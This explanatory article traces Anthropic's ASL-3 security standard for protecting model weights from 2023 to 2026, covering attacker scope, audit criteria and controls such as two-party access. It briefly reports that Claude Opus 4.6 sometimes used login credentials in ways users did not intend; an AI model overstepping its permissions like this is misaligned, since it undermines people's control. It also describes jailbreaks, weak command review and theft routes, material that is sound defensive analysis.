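# Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard for Model Weights, from the 2023 Policy to the 2025 Activation

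## What the ASL-3 security standard protects and how it changed

The ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) Security Standard is a set of requirements for protecting AI models against theft. Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude, wrote it as part of its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which ties a model's safeguards to the dangerous things it can do. Anthropic published the policy in September 2023, rewrote the ASL-3 requirements in October 2024, narrowed them on 14 May 2025 and put them into force on 22 May, when it released Claude Opus 4.

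The standard is mainly meant to protect model weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model turns a user's text into a reply. Producing the weights takes a great deal of computing and research, but anyone who copies the files gets the model without doing that work.

### What a thief gains

Ordinary customers have no access to the weights. They exchange text with servers that run the model, so the developer can intervene at several points. In its announcement of the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic described classifiers, separate AI systems that read prompts and replies in real time and block a narrow class of material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Slower, more powerful classifiers check afterwards for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model past its safeguards. Anthropic explained in a separate account of its safeguards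 that staff manually vet the few users who get access without the blocking. The company also pays outsiders who report universal jailbreaks.

These safeguards don't apply if someone steals the weights and runs the model on other hardware. The model then runs without classifiers, and Anthropic has no record of the prompts and no account to close.

Stolen weights retain one safeguard, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests and that training changes the weights. A stolen model will therefore at first refuse much of what the hosted one refuses, but fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on chosen examples, can undo this. Anthropic (2023) wrote in the first version of the policy that refusal training "can almost certainly be fine-tuned away" for less than 1% of the cost of training the model. The company therefore decided to judge a model's danger by its underlying knowledge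 and abilities, whether or not the model would cooperate. It kept that assumption in version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). Under that version, staff must treat theft as a possibility and so test models without the effects of refusal training.

Theft is also hard to reverse. When someone finds a jailbreak, Anthropic can train a new classifier on examples of it and block it for every user. It cannot do this for a stolen copy running on someone else's machines, and that copy may become more dangerous as methods for getting more out of existing models improve. Anthropic therefore told its testers to include a safety margin in their estimates, in case someone stole a model in the months after testing and improved it past a danger threshold. In 2023 the company also described what it called a small risk that a stolen model, after such improvements, might survive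 and spread on its own.

A thief still needs costly hardware and people who can operate it, so a theft does not immediately make the model available to everyone, though it could if the thief published the files.

### Safety levels and the two kinds of standard

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories, which require stricter precautions for more dangerous organisms. In the 2023 scheme, ASL-1 covered systems that could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, which might provide some weapons-related information, but too unreliably to be useful in practice. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse if people had access to them, or that showed a low level of ability to act on their own. Anthropic defined a catastrophe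 as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Anthropic pointed out that the comparison with biology is limited because the higher AI levels deal with systems nobody has built, whereas the highest biosafety levels deal with existing pathogens. The company likened its task to "building the airplane while flying it."

The meaning of "ASL" later changed. In 2023, the term could describe a model, as in "an ASL-3 model." According to the changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company decided in October 2024 to use "ASL" only for groups of safeguards. A separate term, Capability Threshold, now referred to the level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. If Anthropic cannot show that a model is safely below a threshold, it must act as though the model has crossed it.

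In version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, two capability thresholds require the ASL-3 Security Standard. A model reaches CBRN-3 when it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It reaches AI R&D-4 when it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic.

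Each level of safeguards has a Deployment Standard, which covers customers and employees with authorised access to the model, and a Security Standard, which covers unauthorised access, theft and tampering. CBRN-3 requires both standards at level 3. AI R&D-4 requires the Security Standard at that level, plus a written argument that Anthropic has dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own aims.

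The ASL-3 Deployment Standard and the ASL-3 Security Standard can fail separately. A jailbreak that circulates online is evidence about the Deployment Standard but reveals almost nothing about whether an intruder could copy the weights. Deployment safeguards depend on security, but security doesn't depend on them. Even flawless classifiers offer no protection once someone has stolen the weights. The Deployment Standard covers an employee who asks the model for help with a weapon, and the Security Standard covers one who copies the weights to a personal drive.

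The ASL-2 Security Standard, the baseline below ASL-3, applied to all of Anthropic's models until May 2025. It calls for security that can likely stop most opportunistic attackers.

### Why promise security in advance

Model weights need protection from the moment they exist, before any customer sees the model and perhaps before anyone knows what it can do. In 2023 Anthropic therefore committed to having the ASL-3 security measures in place before training a model at that level, while the deployment measures could wait until release. Security measures take a long time to build. Anthropic expected the ASL-3 requirements to apply within "the next year or two" (it took twenty months), and guessed that ASL-4 would need several years of planning and some new security research.

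An early commitment also settles in advance whether a model should wait for security work. Once a model is finished, each week of delay loses revenue and gives competitors time to advance. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause the training of more capable models, or delay their release, whenever its safeguards fell behind. That gave the security team a claim on money and staff that it might otherwise have had to argue for each time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, counts this effect as a success, calling it a "forcing function" for safety work that can conflict with immediate commercial priorities. This is the company's judgement of its own policy, but the mechanism is familiar, since public deadlines are harder to move than private ones.

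The promise was also aimed at people outside Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a "Race to the Top" in which a company that publicly adopts a responsible practice attracts recruits and customers who care about it, and rivals then copy the practice to compete. His evidence is mostly his own experience of hiring. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and says those companies soon take an interest. This evidence is anecdotal, and Amodei has a stake in the claim. The evidence of influence on lawmakers is firmer. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, safety frameworks of this type became a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

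One weakness of the policy is that it is a voluntary promise, which Anthropic can rewrite. From the start, Anthropic reserved the right to change it with the approval of its board and after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. It also undertook to publish any change before acting on it. Some revision was inevitable, since nobody in 2023 could specify good controls for systems that did not yet exist, and a rule that works badly in practice should be fixed. But readers can't tell from the procedure alone whether a revision fixed a bad rule or dropped an inconvenient one.

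### The versions and their dates

Anthropic (2026) lists the effective date of each version on its policy page. The table adds the date the company activated the standard.

| Date | Event | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Version 1.0 | Introduced the AI Safety Levels and a first list of ASL-3 security measures |
| 15 October 2024 | Version 2.0 | Replaced detailed measures with broader requirements and set out which attackers were in scope |
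| 31 March 2025 | Version 2.1 | Clarified which Capability Thresholds call for more than ASL-3 safeguards |
| 14 May 2025 | Version 2.2 | Excluded more kinds of insider from the ASL-3 Security Standard |
| 22 May 2025 | Activation | Put the ASL-3 security and deployment standards into force with Claude Opus 4 |
| 24 February 2026 | Version 3.0 | Rewrote the whole policy and separated its own plans from its advice to the industry |

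Activation changed which protections Anthropic had to have running but, unlike the other events, left the policy's text unchanged. The company activated the standard before it had established that Claude Opus 4 needed it. Four smaller revisions followed version 3.0. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, was still the newest version listed when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on 2 December.

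### Three questions to keep apart

The standard covers three things: which attackers Anthropic names, which measures it requires of itself, and what evidence shows that those measures work. Whether the standard became stricter or weaker over these versions depends on which of the three is compared.

No company can guard its weights against everyone, and a teenager with a leaked password calls for different defences from an intelligence service with a recruit on the staff. Anthropic therefore limits its commitment to certain groups of attackers. Version 2.2 of the policy, for example, covers criminal hacker groups but not a state programme that singles out Anthropic. If an out-of-scope attacker stole the weights, the loss could be just as grave, but the theft would not by itself show that Anthropic had broken its commitment. Anthropic also undertook to be "highly protected" against most attackers'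 attempts, which is a matter of degree and leaves room for dispute about how much protection is enough.

When Anthropic activated the standard in 2025, it reported more than 100 security controls. They included two-party control, under which a second person must approve any request for access to the weights, and an early form of egress bandwidth control, which limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The company aimed the controls chiefly at sophisticated attackers without state backing. The number of controls is hard to interpret by itself, because one firm may count as a single control what another counts as five, and a long list can still leave some routes to the weights poorly protected. It is more useful to ask which attacker each control would stop, and at what point in the attack.

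Staff may work around a security rule, or software may enforce it on most machines but miss a few, so Version 2.2 has a separate criterion on audits. Anthropic must plan for independent checks of its assumptions about attackers, audits that sample the controls to see whether they operate, and attempts by skilled outsiders to break in. It must also compile a Safeguards Report, an internal document arguing that it has met the standard. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated employee, then decide whether the argument succeeds. Even a detailed description of a control is not evidence that it works, which requires a test result. In its report on the activation, Anthropic conceded that the first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect," a candid statement that does not identify the faults.

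A security standard can add controls while covering fewer potential attackers. Suppose a fictional developer, Larch, protects its weights with 40 controls and promises to stop both outside hackers and its own staff, including the 30 engineers who work with the weights every day. A year later, Larch has added 20 controls, all against hackers, including better-guarded laptops, faster software updates, and decoy files that raise an alarm when opened. In the same revision, it declares the 30 engineers out of scope, although they are the people best placed to steal the weights. Larch could truthfully call the revised standard stronger, and a critic could truthfully call it weaker.

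After this change, Larch may still have all its old controls on engineers, and some of its new controls may also hinder them by accident. But the company no longer has to show that the old controls would stop an engineer, and a manager could later drop one to save time without breaking a company commitment.

Anthropic's own changes in May 2025 were similarly close together. On 14 May the company removed more groups of insiders from the standard's scope, and on 22 May it announced its 100-odd controls and pledged to keep improving its defences against "more sophisticated insider threats."

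## Comparing the 2023 and 2024 requirements

Anthropic's October 2024 rewrite replaced the goal of the ASL-3 security requirements, the description of the attackers and nearly all of the measures, while the May 2025 change altered a single footnote. Anyone judging whether the company lowered its standard in 2025 therefore needs to know how far it had already moved from its 2023 promise.

### The commitments of 2023

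Version 1.0 of the policy, which did not yet use the term "Security Standard", put Anthropic's commitments on weight theft under "containment measures". That term also covered the risk of a model copying its own weights out of the company. This risk mattered little at ASL-3, because Anthropic judged an ASL-3 model "unlikely to overcome even simple security measures" meant to prevent this.

Two of the containment measures concerned theft. Anthropic would protect its models' weights and code, and would restrict knowledge of its training techniques and hyperparameters (settings engineers choose before training) to staff who needed it. Someone who learns how a company trains a dangerous model may be able to build another without stealing any weights. The remaining measure required Anthropic to define ASL-4, and tests for its warning signs, before training its first ASL-3 model.

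Anthropic's commitment on model weights depended on the type of attacker. Non-state attackers were to be "unlikely to be able to steal model weights", while advanced attackers, such as states, were to be unable to steal them "without significant expense." A state could therefore steal the weights without Anthropic having broken its commitment, provided the theft was expensive. Anthropic did not specify an amount, and an expense that would ruin a criminal gang is minor for a large intelligence service. The appendix described the commitment more loosely, as "some defense against state-level attackers."

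A footnote defined non-state attackers as both persistent and opportunistic, including hacker groups, terrorist groups and industrial spies. Anthropic left out "a small number (~10)" of non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state, and wrote that it would consider measures against them and against states at higher safety levels. The main promise therefore excluded the best-equipped non-state attackers from the beginning, though the phrase "advanced threat actors" probably brought them under the promise about expense.

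Anthropic set out the detailed measures in an appendix, based on a report that the research institute RAND was then preparing on securing model weights. Anthropic would keep an inventory of all the software components it used and sign its software cryptographically to prevent tampering. It would buy hardware from security-minded manufacturers, keep sensitive weights in central, restricted storage and sweep its premises for intrusions. Employees would access the weights "via managed interfaces rather than direct downloads", would know they were being monitored, and could run only approved software on their computers. The programme against insider threats would require "multi-party controls", so that nobody could act alone. Anthropic would also limit how many queries anyone could send to a model with one set of credentials, and set up honeypots, decoys that reveal intruders who interact with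 them.

An outsider could check some of these measures more easily than others. An auditor could test the rule on downloads by trying to download the weights to an employee's laptop. The limit on queries had no number attached, so any limit, however high, would have satisfied it. Anthropic also wrote that "diverse security experience" should contribute to its defences, but did not specify anything an auditor could test.

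Anthropic called the entries "security themes" and the appendix a high-level summary. It promised to publish a fuller list of the ASL-3 measures it had implemented after RAND released its report, which it did in May 2024. That October, Zach Stein-Perlman (2024), who compares AI companies' safety commitments, pointed out in the discussion of his post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that Anthropic had never published the list.

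Version 1.0 did not require an outside audit specific to ASL-3. The ASL-3 measures were added to those for ASL-2, which already included "mandatory external reviews" and outside validation such as SOC 2, in which an independent auditor examines a company's controls. Anthropic used the phrase "external audits" only in its early thoughts about ASL-4. For ASL-3, it committed to penetration tests, in which testers try to break in, and to a dedicated security red team, which plays the attacker and has continuing access to the company's designs and code. Anthropic also promised many dozens of hours of red-teaming by world-class experts on each weapons topic, but this was a deployment measure to test whether they could get dangerous information out of the model, not whether anyone could steal it.

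### The attackers and criteria of 2024

In version 2.0, Anthropic undertook to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights." It then named the attackers it meant:

- **In scope:** hacktivists (people who break into computers for a political cause), criminal hacker groups, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's own employees, and state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques.
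- **Out of scope:** state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing that can develop new attack chains using zero-day flaws.

An attack chain is the series of steps an intruder takes from a first foothold to the target. A zero-day flaw is one the software's maker does not yet know about. A footnote to the word "employees" made an exception for highly sophisticated insiders whom a state has compromised.

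Whether the standard covers a state attack depends on the method. It covers an intelligence service that sends the same malicious email to thousands of companies, but not the same service if it designs an attack for Anthropic alone or recruits one of its employees. After a theft, investigators might struggle to tell which kind of attack had happened, and so whether the company had failed to meet its standard. Anthropic was also not wholly consistent about states, since the policy's executive summary described the goal as high protection against "non-state attackers" and did not mention untargeted state programmes.

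Anthropic's stated reason for the exclusions was that further testing should confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm," not that some attackers are too strong to stop. This is plausible for weapons, because a state with its own weapons laboratories gains little from a model whose danger is that it helps people with an undergraduate degree. The argument is weaker if the state then sells the weights, leaks them or loses them to another thief, since people with undergraduate degrees would then have the model too. It also doesn't apply to a model that can automate AI research, which a state could use immediately. Anthropic seems to have recognised this, because in the same version it expected such a model to need a higher standard that protects against theft by states.

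Besides naming attackers, the new standard set four criteria that Anthropic would have to satisfy to show that it had complied.

The threat modelling criterion requires Anthropic to work out which attackers threaten which assets, and by what routes, and to specify how it will update this analysis over time. Anthropic named MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real intruders have used, as an example of good practice. Version 1.0 contained threat models for how people might misuse a stolen model, but it did not require Anthropic to identify the ways a model could be stolen.

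Most of the 2023 measures appear in shortened form under the 2024 criterion on security frameworks. Anthropic must align its controls with established industry standards and extend them where necessary. It must also build strong access controls around sensitive assets, secure the software and hardware supply chain for its models, and monitor for threats. Under each aim, it listed possible controls after the words "We expect this will include", such as encryption, "weight access minimization", a software inventory and traps for intruders. Anthropic can therefore choose which controls it uses to meet the required aims. The company also added a rough share of its staff that should work on security and a list of outside guidance to follow "where appropriate", including RAND's finished report.

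The audit criterion is more detailed than anything in the 2023 text on ASL-3, but it requires little. Anthropic must develop plans to audit its security programme and to share the findings with management. The criterion mentions independent checks, sampling and outside testing only as things Anthropic expected the plans to include. Taken literally, it would let a company comply with a good plan and no completed audit.

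The last criterion covers models that run in third-party environments, meaning on a partner's systems. Anthropic must document how those models will meet the other criteria. In 2023, it addressed the same problem with contracts that had to bind partners to the same or similar safety measures.

Anthropic also changed what would happen if a model needed the ASL-3 measures before they were ready. Under version 1.0, Anthropic had to pause training. If a model had already passed the threshold, the company had to lock down access to the weights immediately, and senior staff would decide whether the danger justified deleting them. Under version 2.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve a stopgap that gave "the same level of assurance", such as keeping the weights on an isolated network built for that purpose. Anthropic committed to deleting the weights if no stopgap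 was adequate, but expected the stopgap option to make deletion rare.

### The two texts side by side

The table compares Anthropic's written ASL-3 security requirements from 2023 and 2024. "Made vaguer" means that the 2024 version keeps a requirement's aim but gives less detail that an outsider could check.

| Item | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.0 (2024) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main goal | Non-state attackers "unlikely to be able to steal" weights | "Highly protected" against most attackers' attempts | Made vaguer |
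| Ordinary non-state attackers | Hacker groups, terrorist groups, industrial spies | Five named kinds, from hacktivists to corporate espionage teams | Kept, in more detail |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources | Outside the main goal | Out of scope | Kept |
| States that target Anthropic | Theft must involve significant expense | Out of scope | Dropped |
| Untargeted state campaigns | Theft must involve significant expense | In scope for high protection | Added |
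| Employees | Insider controls, with no statement of scope | In scope, with one exception | Added |
| Secrecy of training techniques | Need-to-know access | No mention under ASL-3 | Dropped |
| Access to weights | Managed interfaces, no direct downloads, multi-party controls | Access management and minimisation | Made vaguer |
| Software supply chain | Inventory, signed software, two named standards | Inventory and integrity checks expected | Made vaguer |
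| Decoys for intruders | Honeypots | "Intruder deception techniques" expected | Kept |
| Limit on queries per set of credentials | Required, with no number | No mention | Dropped |
| Dedicated security red team | Required | No mention | Dropped |
| Independent expert red-teamers | No requirement | Expected in the audit plans | Added |
| Threat model for theft | No requirement | Required, with plans for revision | Added |
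| Audit of the controls | External reviews carried over from ASL-2 | Plans for audits, with findings to management | Added |
| Models on partners' systems | Contracts with the same or similar safety measures | Documentation that models meet the criteria | Kept, in a new form |
| Public account of security | Fuller list of implemented measures | Plans, and summaries of Safeguards Reports | Made vaguer |

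In the changelog of version 2.0, Anthropic described the new ASL-3 requirements as "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused", and explained that it wanted to adapt its safeguards as its understanding of the risks improved. This accurately describes the changes to the controls. Anthropic also wrote that it had "clarified" which attackers were in scope. That word fits the longer list of criminals and spies, but it understates the change for states. The 2023 standard was meant to ensure that even a state that singled out Anthropic would face significant expense. In 2024, Anthropic made no commitment about such a state under ASL-3, and the changelog doesn't mention that the 2023 commitment was dropped.

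In return, the 2024 policy required Anthropic to be highly protected against untargeted state campaigns, whereas the 2023 policy only required it to make them expensive. But a state that wants a leading model's weights has good reason to target the company that holds them, so Anthropic probably gave up more than it added. It is hard to say how much more, because the 2023 requirement was so loose that it may have constrained Anthropic very little.

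The changelog does record an outright removal from the ASL-2 baseline. In 2023 Anthropic committed to monitoring for large-scale abuse that uses prompts to extract details of a model, such as distillation. Distillation trains a new model on an existing model's answers, which gives it some of the existing model's abilities without access to the weights. In 2024 Anthropic withdrew the commitment to protect against "scaled attacks and distillation attacks" at ASL-2, reasoning that models at that level had not reached potentially harmful thresholds.

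The argument is reasonable for ASL-2, since a copy of a harmless model should also be harmless. But by the same reasoning, the protection ought to return at ASL-3, and Anthropic acknowledged that distillation "remains a concern for more capable models". The new ASL-3 Security Standard covers weight theft but has no clause on distillation. The 2023 limit on queries, which could have slowed distillation, is also gone. Monitoring under the Deployment Standard might catch some attempts, but its criteria concern catastrophic misuse of the model and do not mention copying.

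### The list of planned controls

Alongside version 2.0, Anthropic published a list of 17 security controls planned for ASL-3, labelled "non-binding descriptions of our future ASL-3 safeguard plans". The list contained much of the detail missing from the new policy. The plans included restricting access to training techniques and hyperparameters, giving researchers tools that work without direct access to the weights, and requiring several people to authorise access.

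Some entries were more concrete than their 2023 counterparts. Anthropic planned to set up honeypots that included fake model weights and to sweep its offices for surveillance devices with detection equipment. It would allow only approved software to run on all employees' computers and would cut off access for devices that missed critical updates. It would collect its main security logs in one system so that analysts and software could search them for signs of an attack. Outside testers would simulate sophisticated attacks, including one by an insider and one through the software supply chain. An Executive Risk Council would oversee the security programmes. Other entries remained general, such as the plan to "enhance usability and security of research tools". The list also omitted the limit on queries per set of credentials, which Anthropic had dropped from the policy.

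The list does not show that any particular control exists, and Anthropic would break no commitment if it never made the fake weights. Anthropic wrote that many of the measures were already in place but did not identify them, and it kept the descriptions general to avoid helping attackers. It gave no completion dates for the rest and no test results for any of them.

A non-binding plan is still useful to outsiders, mainly because they can compare it with what the company later does. The October 2024 list doesn't limit how fast data can leave the company's systems, but Anthropic featured such a limit, called egress bandwidth control, prominently when it activated the standard seven months later. Outsiders can see that the plan changed and ask what the company learned in between. They could also notice if the company had quietly dropped a planned control. Experts can criticise a plan while there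 is time to change it, and other companies can borrow from it. Stein-Perlman argued that a company unwilling to make specific commitments should at least share its plans, and he tentatively thought these plans looked good.

A public description may also restrain the company that writes it. Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the later rewrite of Anthropic's policy, gives an example in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. After Anthropic published its report on the ASL-3 safeguards in 2025, staff considering changes to how the company used its classifiers often pointed out that they would have to explain them in the report's next update. Karnofsky thinks this discouraged changes that would increase risk, without forbidding any. His example concerns deployment, and the report described safeguards already in use, so a list of future security plans probably has a weaker effect. The effect also depends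 on someone expecting an explanation. Version 2.0 required Anthropic to publish its plans for security safeguards, but not to explain each departure from them.

Publishing a policy cannot settle whether a company follows it. In May 2024, commenters on the LessWrong post *Anthropic Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* discussed this problem in relation to Anthropic's internal policy for reporting breaches of its commitments. One commenter wanted more detail, because a company could publish what Anthropic had published and still have a weak or fake system. An Anthropic employee answered that even the full document would mean little compared with whether staff used the policy, and that releasing internal documents takes time and invites misreadings. The commenter then proposed that Anthropic show the policy to an external auditor, who would publish an opinion on it. The same arrangement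 would suit security controls, since publishing them in full could help a thief.

### Fixing the controls or fixing the goal

Anthropic argued for the new approach in *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), published in May of that year, before it wrote the new text. It observed that safeguards, and even the methods for assessing them, are often hard to define in advance in a fast-moving field. For security, it proposed to state the goal of defending against non-state attackers without specifying detailed controls. It would pair this goal with an "attestation process" that the safeguards must pass before use, involving detailed lists of controls, review by disinterested experts and board approval.

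The argument for setting a goal rather than listing controls is that a thief looks for the weakest route to the weights, and that route changes as the company moves its systems, hires people and fixes old flaws. If a policy from 2023 requires honeypots, the company must spend money on them even when its own analysis shows that employees' laptops are the main danger. It could also obey the rule by placing a decoy where no intruder would look. A goal directs attention to whether the attacker fails. The disadvantage is that a failure to meet the goal is harder to notice than a missing honeypot, because "highly protected" means little until someone specifies what evidence would count against it.

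The attestation process is therefore important, and version 2.0 included less of it than Anthropic had sketched in May. The Safeguards Report would document the controls. Independent validation became something Anthropic expected to include in its audit plans. Board approval was missing. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would make the decision and share it with the board before going ahead.

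The experience Anthropic cited in favour of flexibility also had little to do with security. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), it said a review of the policy's first year had shown the need for "more flexibility" in its policies. The lapses it found were all in model testing. For example, one round of tests finished three days late, and some tests omitted standard techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. These lapses may show that rigid testing schedules work badly, but they are not evidence that the 2023 list of security measures had forced anyone to waste effort.

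Stein-Perlman at first criticized the new security text. He called it "more vague and meta" than the old one, wrote that Anthropic had abandoned various specifics, and described it as "more like talking about security themes than making an object-level if-then commitment". An if-then commitment is a promise to have a particular control in place if a model becomes dangerous in a particular way. He also thought the text was far from passing the "LeCun test", named after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who doubts that AI poses catastrophic risks. To pass, a safety policy must still work at a company whose leaders share those doubts. Such leaders could easily persuade themselves that they were "highly protected".

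The complaint about themes also applies to the old text, since Anthropic used the word "themes" for its 2023 measures too. The rule on downloads was a checkable commitment, but many of the measures listed with it were not. Another participant in the discussion passed on a criticism from SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI companies' risk management, that the new policy as a whole was weaker and vaguer. One person who replied agreed that it was vaguer, but thought the ASL-3 security standard was no weaker than before and called both versions of it "quite vague".

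An objection from a commenter named Ryan changed Stein-Perlman's mind. Ryan accepted that Anthropic had dropped specifics about controls, but argued that it had become much more specific about what it had to defend against and how it should model threats and validate its defences. He considered these more important than anything else in the standard. The table supports him on the range of attackers and on threat modelling, but less clearly on audits. Ryan also thought the guidance on auditing was too imprecise for the policy to pass the LeCun test.

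Stein-Perlman then edited his comment to say he agreed. He still wished that strong commitments to particular controls were the best option, but he wrote that nobody knew which safeguards would matter most, and that "tying hands to implement specific mitigations would waste resources." He now preferred commitments about how a company should choose and justify its safeguards, but said strong versions of these would require external auditing.

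That proviso was contested too. In the same discussion, an Anthropic employee wrote that he knew of no third party able to do such an audit, and called the idea "a fabricated option". Stein-Perlman replied that Anthropic could be trying much harder, and that auditors could examine security as well as models' abilities. Someone from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, acknowledged that METR had limited capacity but thought the companies' unwillingness to share access and information was the bigger obstacle.

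The employee's objection is not very persuasive when applied to security. In 2024 nobody had much practice auditing a company's claims about how dangerous its models were, but penetration testing and access-control audits were established trades, and Anthropic had relied on both in its policy since 2023. An auditor of weight security would have faced new questions about AI systems, but most of the work would have been familiar.

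An outcome-based standard also needs an outcome that everyone understands in the same way, and Karnofsky's account suggests that Anthropic did not have one. He wrote in 2026 that some people had believed the ASL-3 security standard was meant to stop even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights from stealing them, while others had thought the company was aiming for less. In his view, Anthropic could not realistically have reached the more demanding goal in the time it had, and probably met the easier one even without some of the controls it had worked hardest to build.

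## Controlling who can reach the weights

A goal such as being "highly protected" is too general to build from, so engineers first have to work out how someone might steal the weights and then put obstacles in the way. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the report that accompanied the release of Claude Opus 4, lists six routes an attacker might take.

The report also highlights four of the company's 100-odd controls: two-party control, allowlisting (letting staff devices run only approved programs), change management (rules for reviewing code changes) and a limit on how fast data can leave. The table shows which routes Anthropic said these four would help block.

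| Route | What an attacker might do | Control Anthropic matched to it |
|---|---|---|
| Employee devices | Infect a laptop, trick its owner into revealing a password, or steal the machine | Allowlisting |
| Supply chain | Tamper with a software library, a development tool or a cloud provider that Anthropic relies on | Change management |
| Physical attack | Break into an office to take devices or plant surveillance equipment, or coerce an employee | None of the four |
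| Cloud systems | Get in through an internet-facing server or a badly configured cloud service | None of the four |
| Privilege escalation | Start with limited, legitimate access and extend it to sensitive data | None named, though two-party control fits |
| Exfiltration | Copy the data out over the network, through a compromised device or through an outside service | Limit on outbound data |

An attacker would usually combine several routes. He might infect an engineer's laptop, use her login to reach a storage system she has no reason to open, and then send the weights to an outside file-sharing service. Blocking any one of those steps would stop that theft. To guard against physical attacks and intrusions into cloud systems, Anthropic relied on more ordinary measures, including layered office security, guest management, configuration standards and a security review of infrastructure changes.

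### Two-party control from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic recommended two-party control before it had a Responsible Scaling Policy. Its July 2023 post "Frontier Model Security" urged companies building the most advanced models to adopt "multi-party authorization". According to McKay, in *Anthropic Calls for Stringent Security Safeguards for Frontier AI Models*, this meant that nobody should have unchecked access to critical live systems. An employee who needed access would give a coworker a business reason and get access for a limited time. Anthropic thought even small companies could manage this, and said it was introducing two-party controls itself.

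The idea changed little over the next two years, but Anthropic dropped it from the policy in version 2.0, which replaced the 2023 measures with broader aims.

Anthropic kept this control in its non-binding plans of October 2024 and described it more fully than in the 2023 policy. The company planned to remove "persistent, high-privilege access to model weights" and to grant temporary access with as few permissions as possible. Each grant would require a prompt on a hardware device, a justification and an employee's approval.

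By May 2025 Anthropic was describing a working system of this kind, though its policy no longer named the control as a requirement. This supports Anthropic's argument that it could drop detailed rules without dropping the safeguards. Version 3.4 of the policy doesn't name the control either. In it, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections but refers only to "a number of noteworthy security controls".

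It is less clear how much of the system was new in 2025. Anthropic listed two-party control among the key enhancements it had made for ASL-3, but elsewhere in the same report it referred to its "continued use of two-party control". The company was already introducing such controls in 2023, so the new part was probably the automation of an existing control.

### How a request works

Under the system Anthropic described, an engineer has no access to a file of weights until she requests it, even if she needs to open the file to find out why a model fails to load on new hardware.

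She first proves her identity with a physical security key, a small device that she plugs into her computer or holds against it. The key responds only to the website it is registered with, so if she types her password into a fake login page, the thief gets the password but no usable response from the key.

She then enters a justification. This gives her colleague something to check, and it gives investigators something to compare with what she actually did.

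A second person must approve the request when she makes it, because approval given weeks in advance would amount to permanent access. Reviewing the request at that moment also lets the approver contact her and ask whether she really sent it.

The permission then expires automatically, so no one has to remember to remove it. Anthropic did not state how long permission lasts. In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic wrote that users of its privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, but that limit may not apply to the permission itself.

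The physical key may also limit what AI agents can do on employees' computers. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had very rarely used login credentials in ways the user did not intend. Security keys normally need a person's touch, so an agent could not complete a request for weights by itself. But if a person obtained access on the same machine, the agent might still use it.

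### What a second approval stops

The main benefit is that one stolen account is no longer enough to obtain the weights. An intruder who takes over an engineer's account can only request them, and a colleague sees the request. An employee who acts alone or is being blackmailed by an outsider faces the same obstacle.

Two-party control also removes standing privileges, meaning access that people keep even when they aren't using it. If 40 engineers have permanent access, a thief can target any of their accounts at any hour, perhaps including those of people who have changed jobs and no longer need the weights. With temporary access, few accounts are open at once. Anthropic pointed out that this also helps with detection, because its security staff have less activity to watch.

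An intruder who already controls the engineer's laptop can get around part of this by waiting until she receives approval for a real task and then acting through her session. By February 2026, Anthropic allowed only approved, company-managed devices to log in to systems containing weights. Its systems also rejected operations on sensitive resources from outside approved network locations, even with valid credentials. These measures should stop an intruder from using her login details on another computer, but not from working through her laptop.

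Two employees who agree to steal the weights can defeat two-party control by approving each other's requests. The control still makes theft harder, because a would-be thief has to find an accomplice and risks approaching someone who reports it. From 14 May 2025, the standard's scope excluded employees who could request access, so the control restrained people whom Anthropic had not promised to stop. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) set a goal of keeping central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027 and using AI to search them for concerning behaviour by insiders. Such a search might identify pairs of employees who approve each other's requests unusually often.

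Careless approval is probably a more common problem than conspiracy. Anthropic has evidence of it from a different kind of review, in which employees check commands before Claude Code, its coding assistant, runs them. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic judged this check "weak against even simple attempts" to make a command look relevant to the user's task. It thought reviewers had probably stopped being careful because almost every command was harmless. Requests for weights are presumably rarer and look more serious, but almost all the requests that approvers see will also be honest.

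Two-party control does little to protect the weights when software accesses them without a person's request. Servers that run the model for customers have to load the weights, and training programs have to save new ones. Nobody can approve each of these operations by hand, so the software needs the kind of standing access that Anthropic wanted to remove from its staff. An attacker who can alter the software can use that access without filing a request. This is presumably why the October 2024 plan combined multi-party approval with mandatory code review for production systems.

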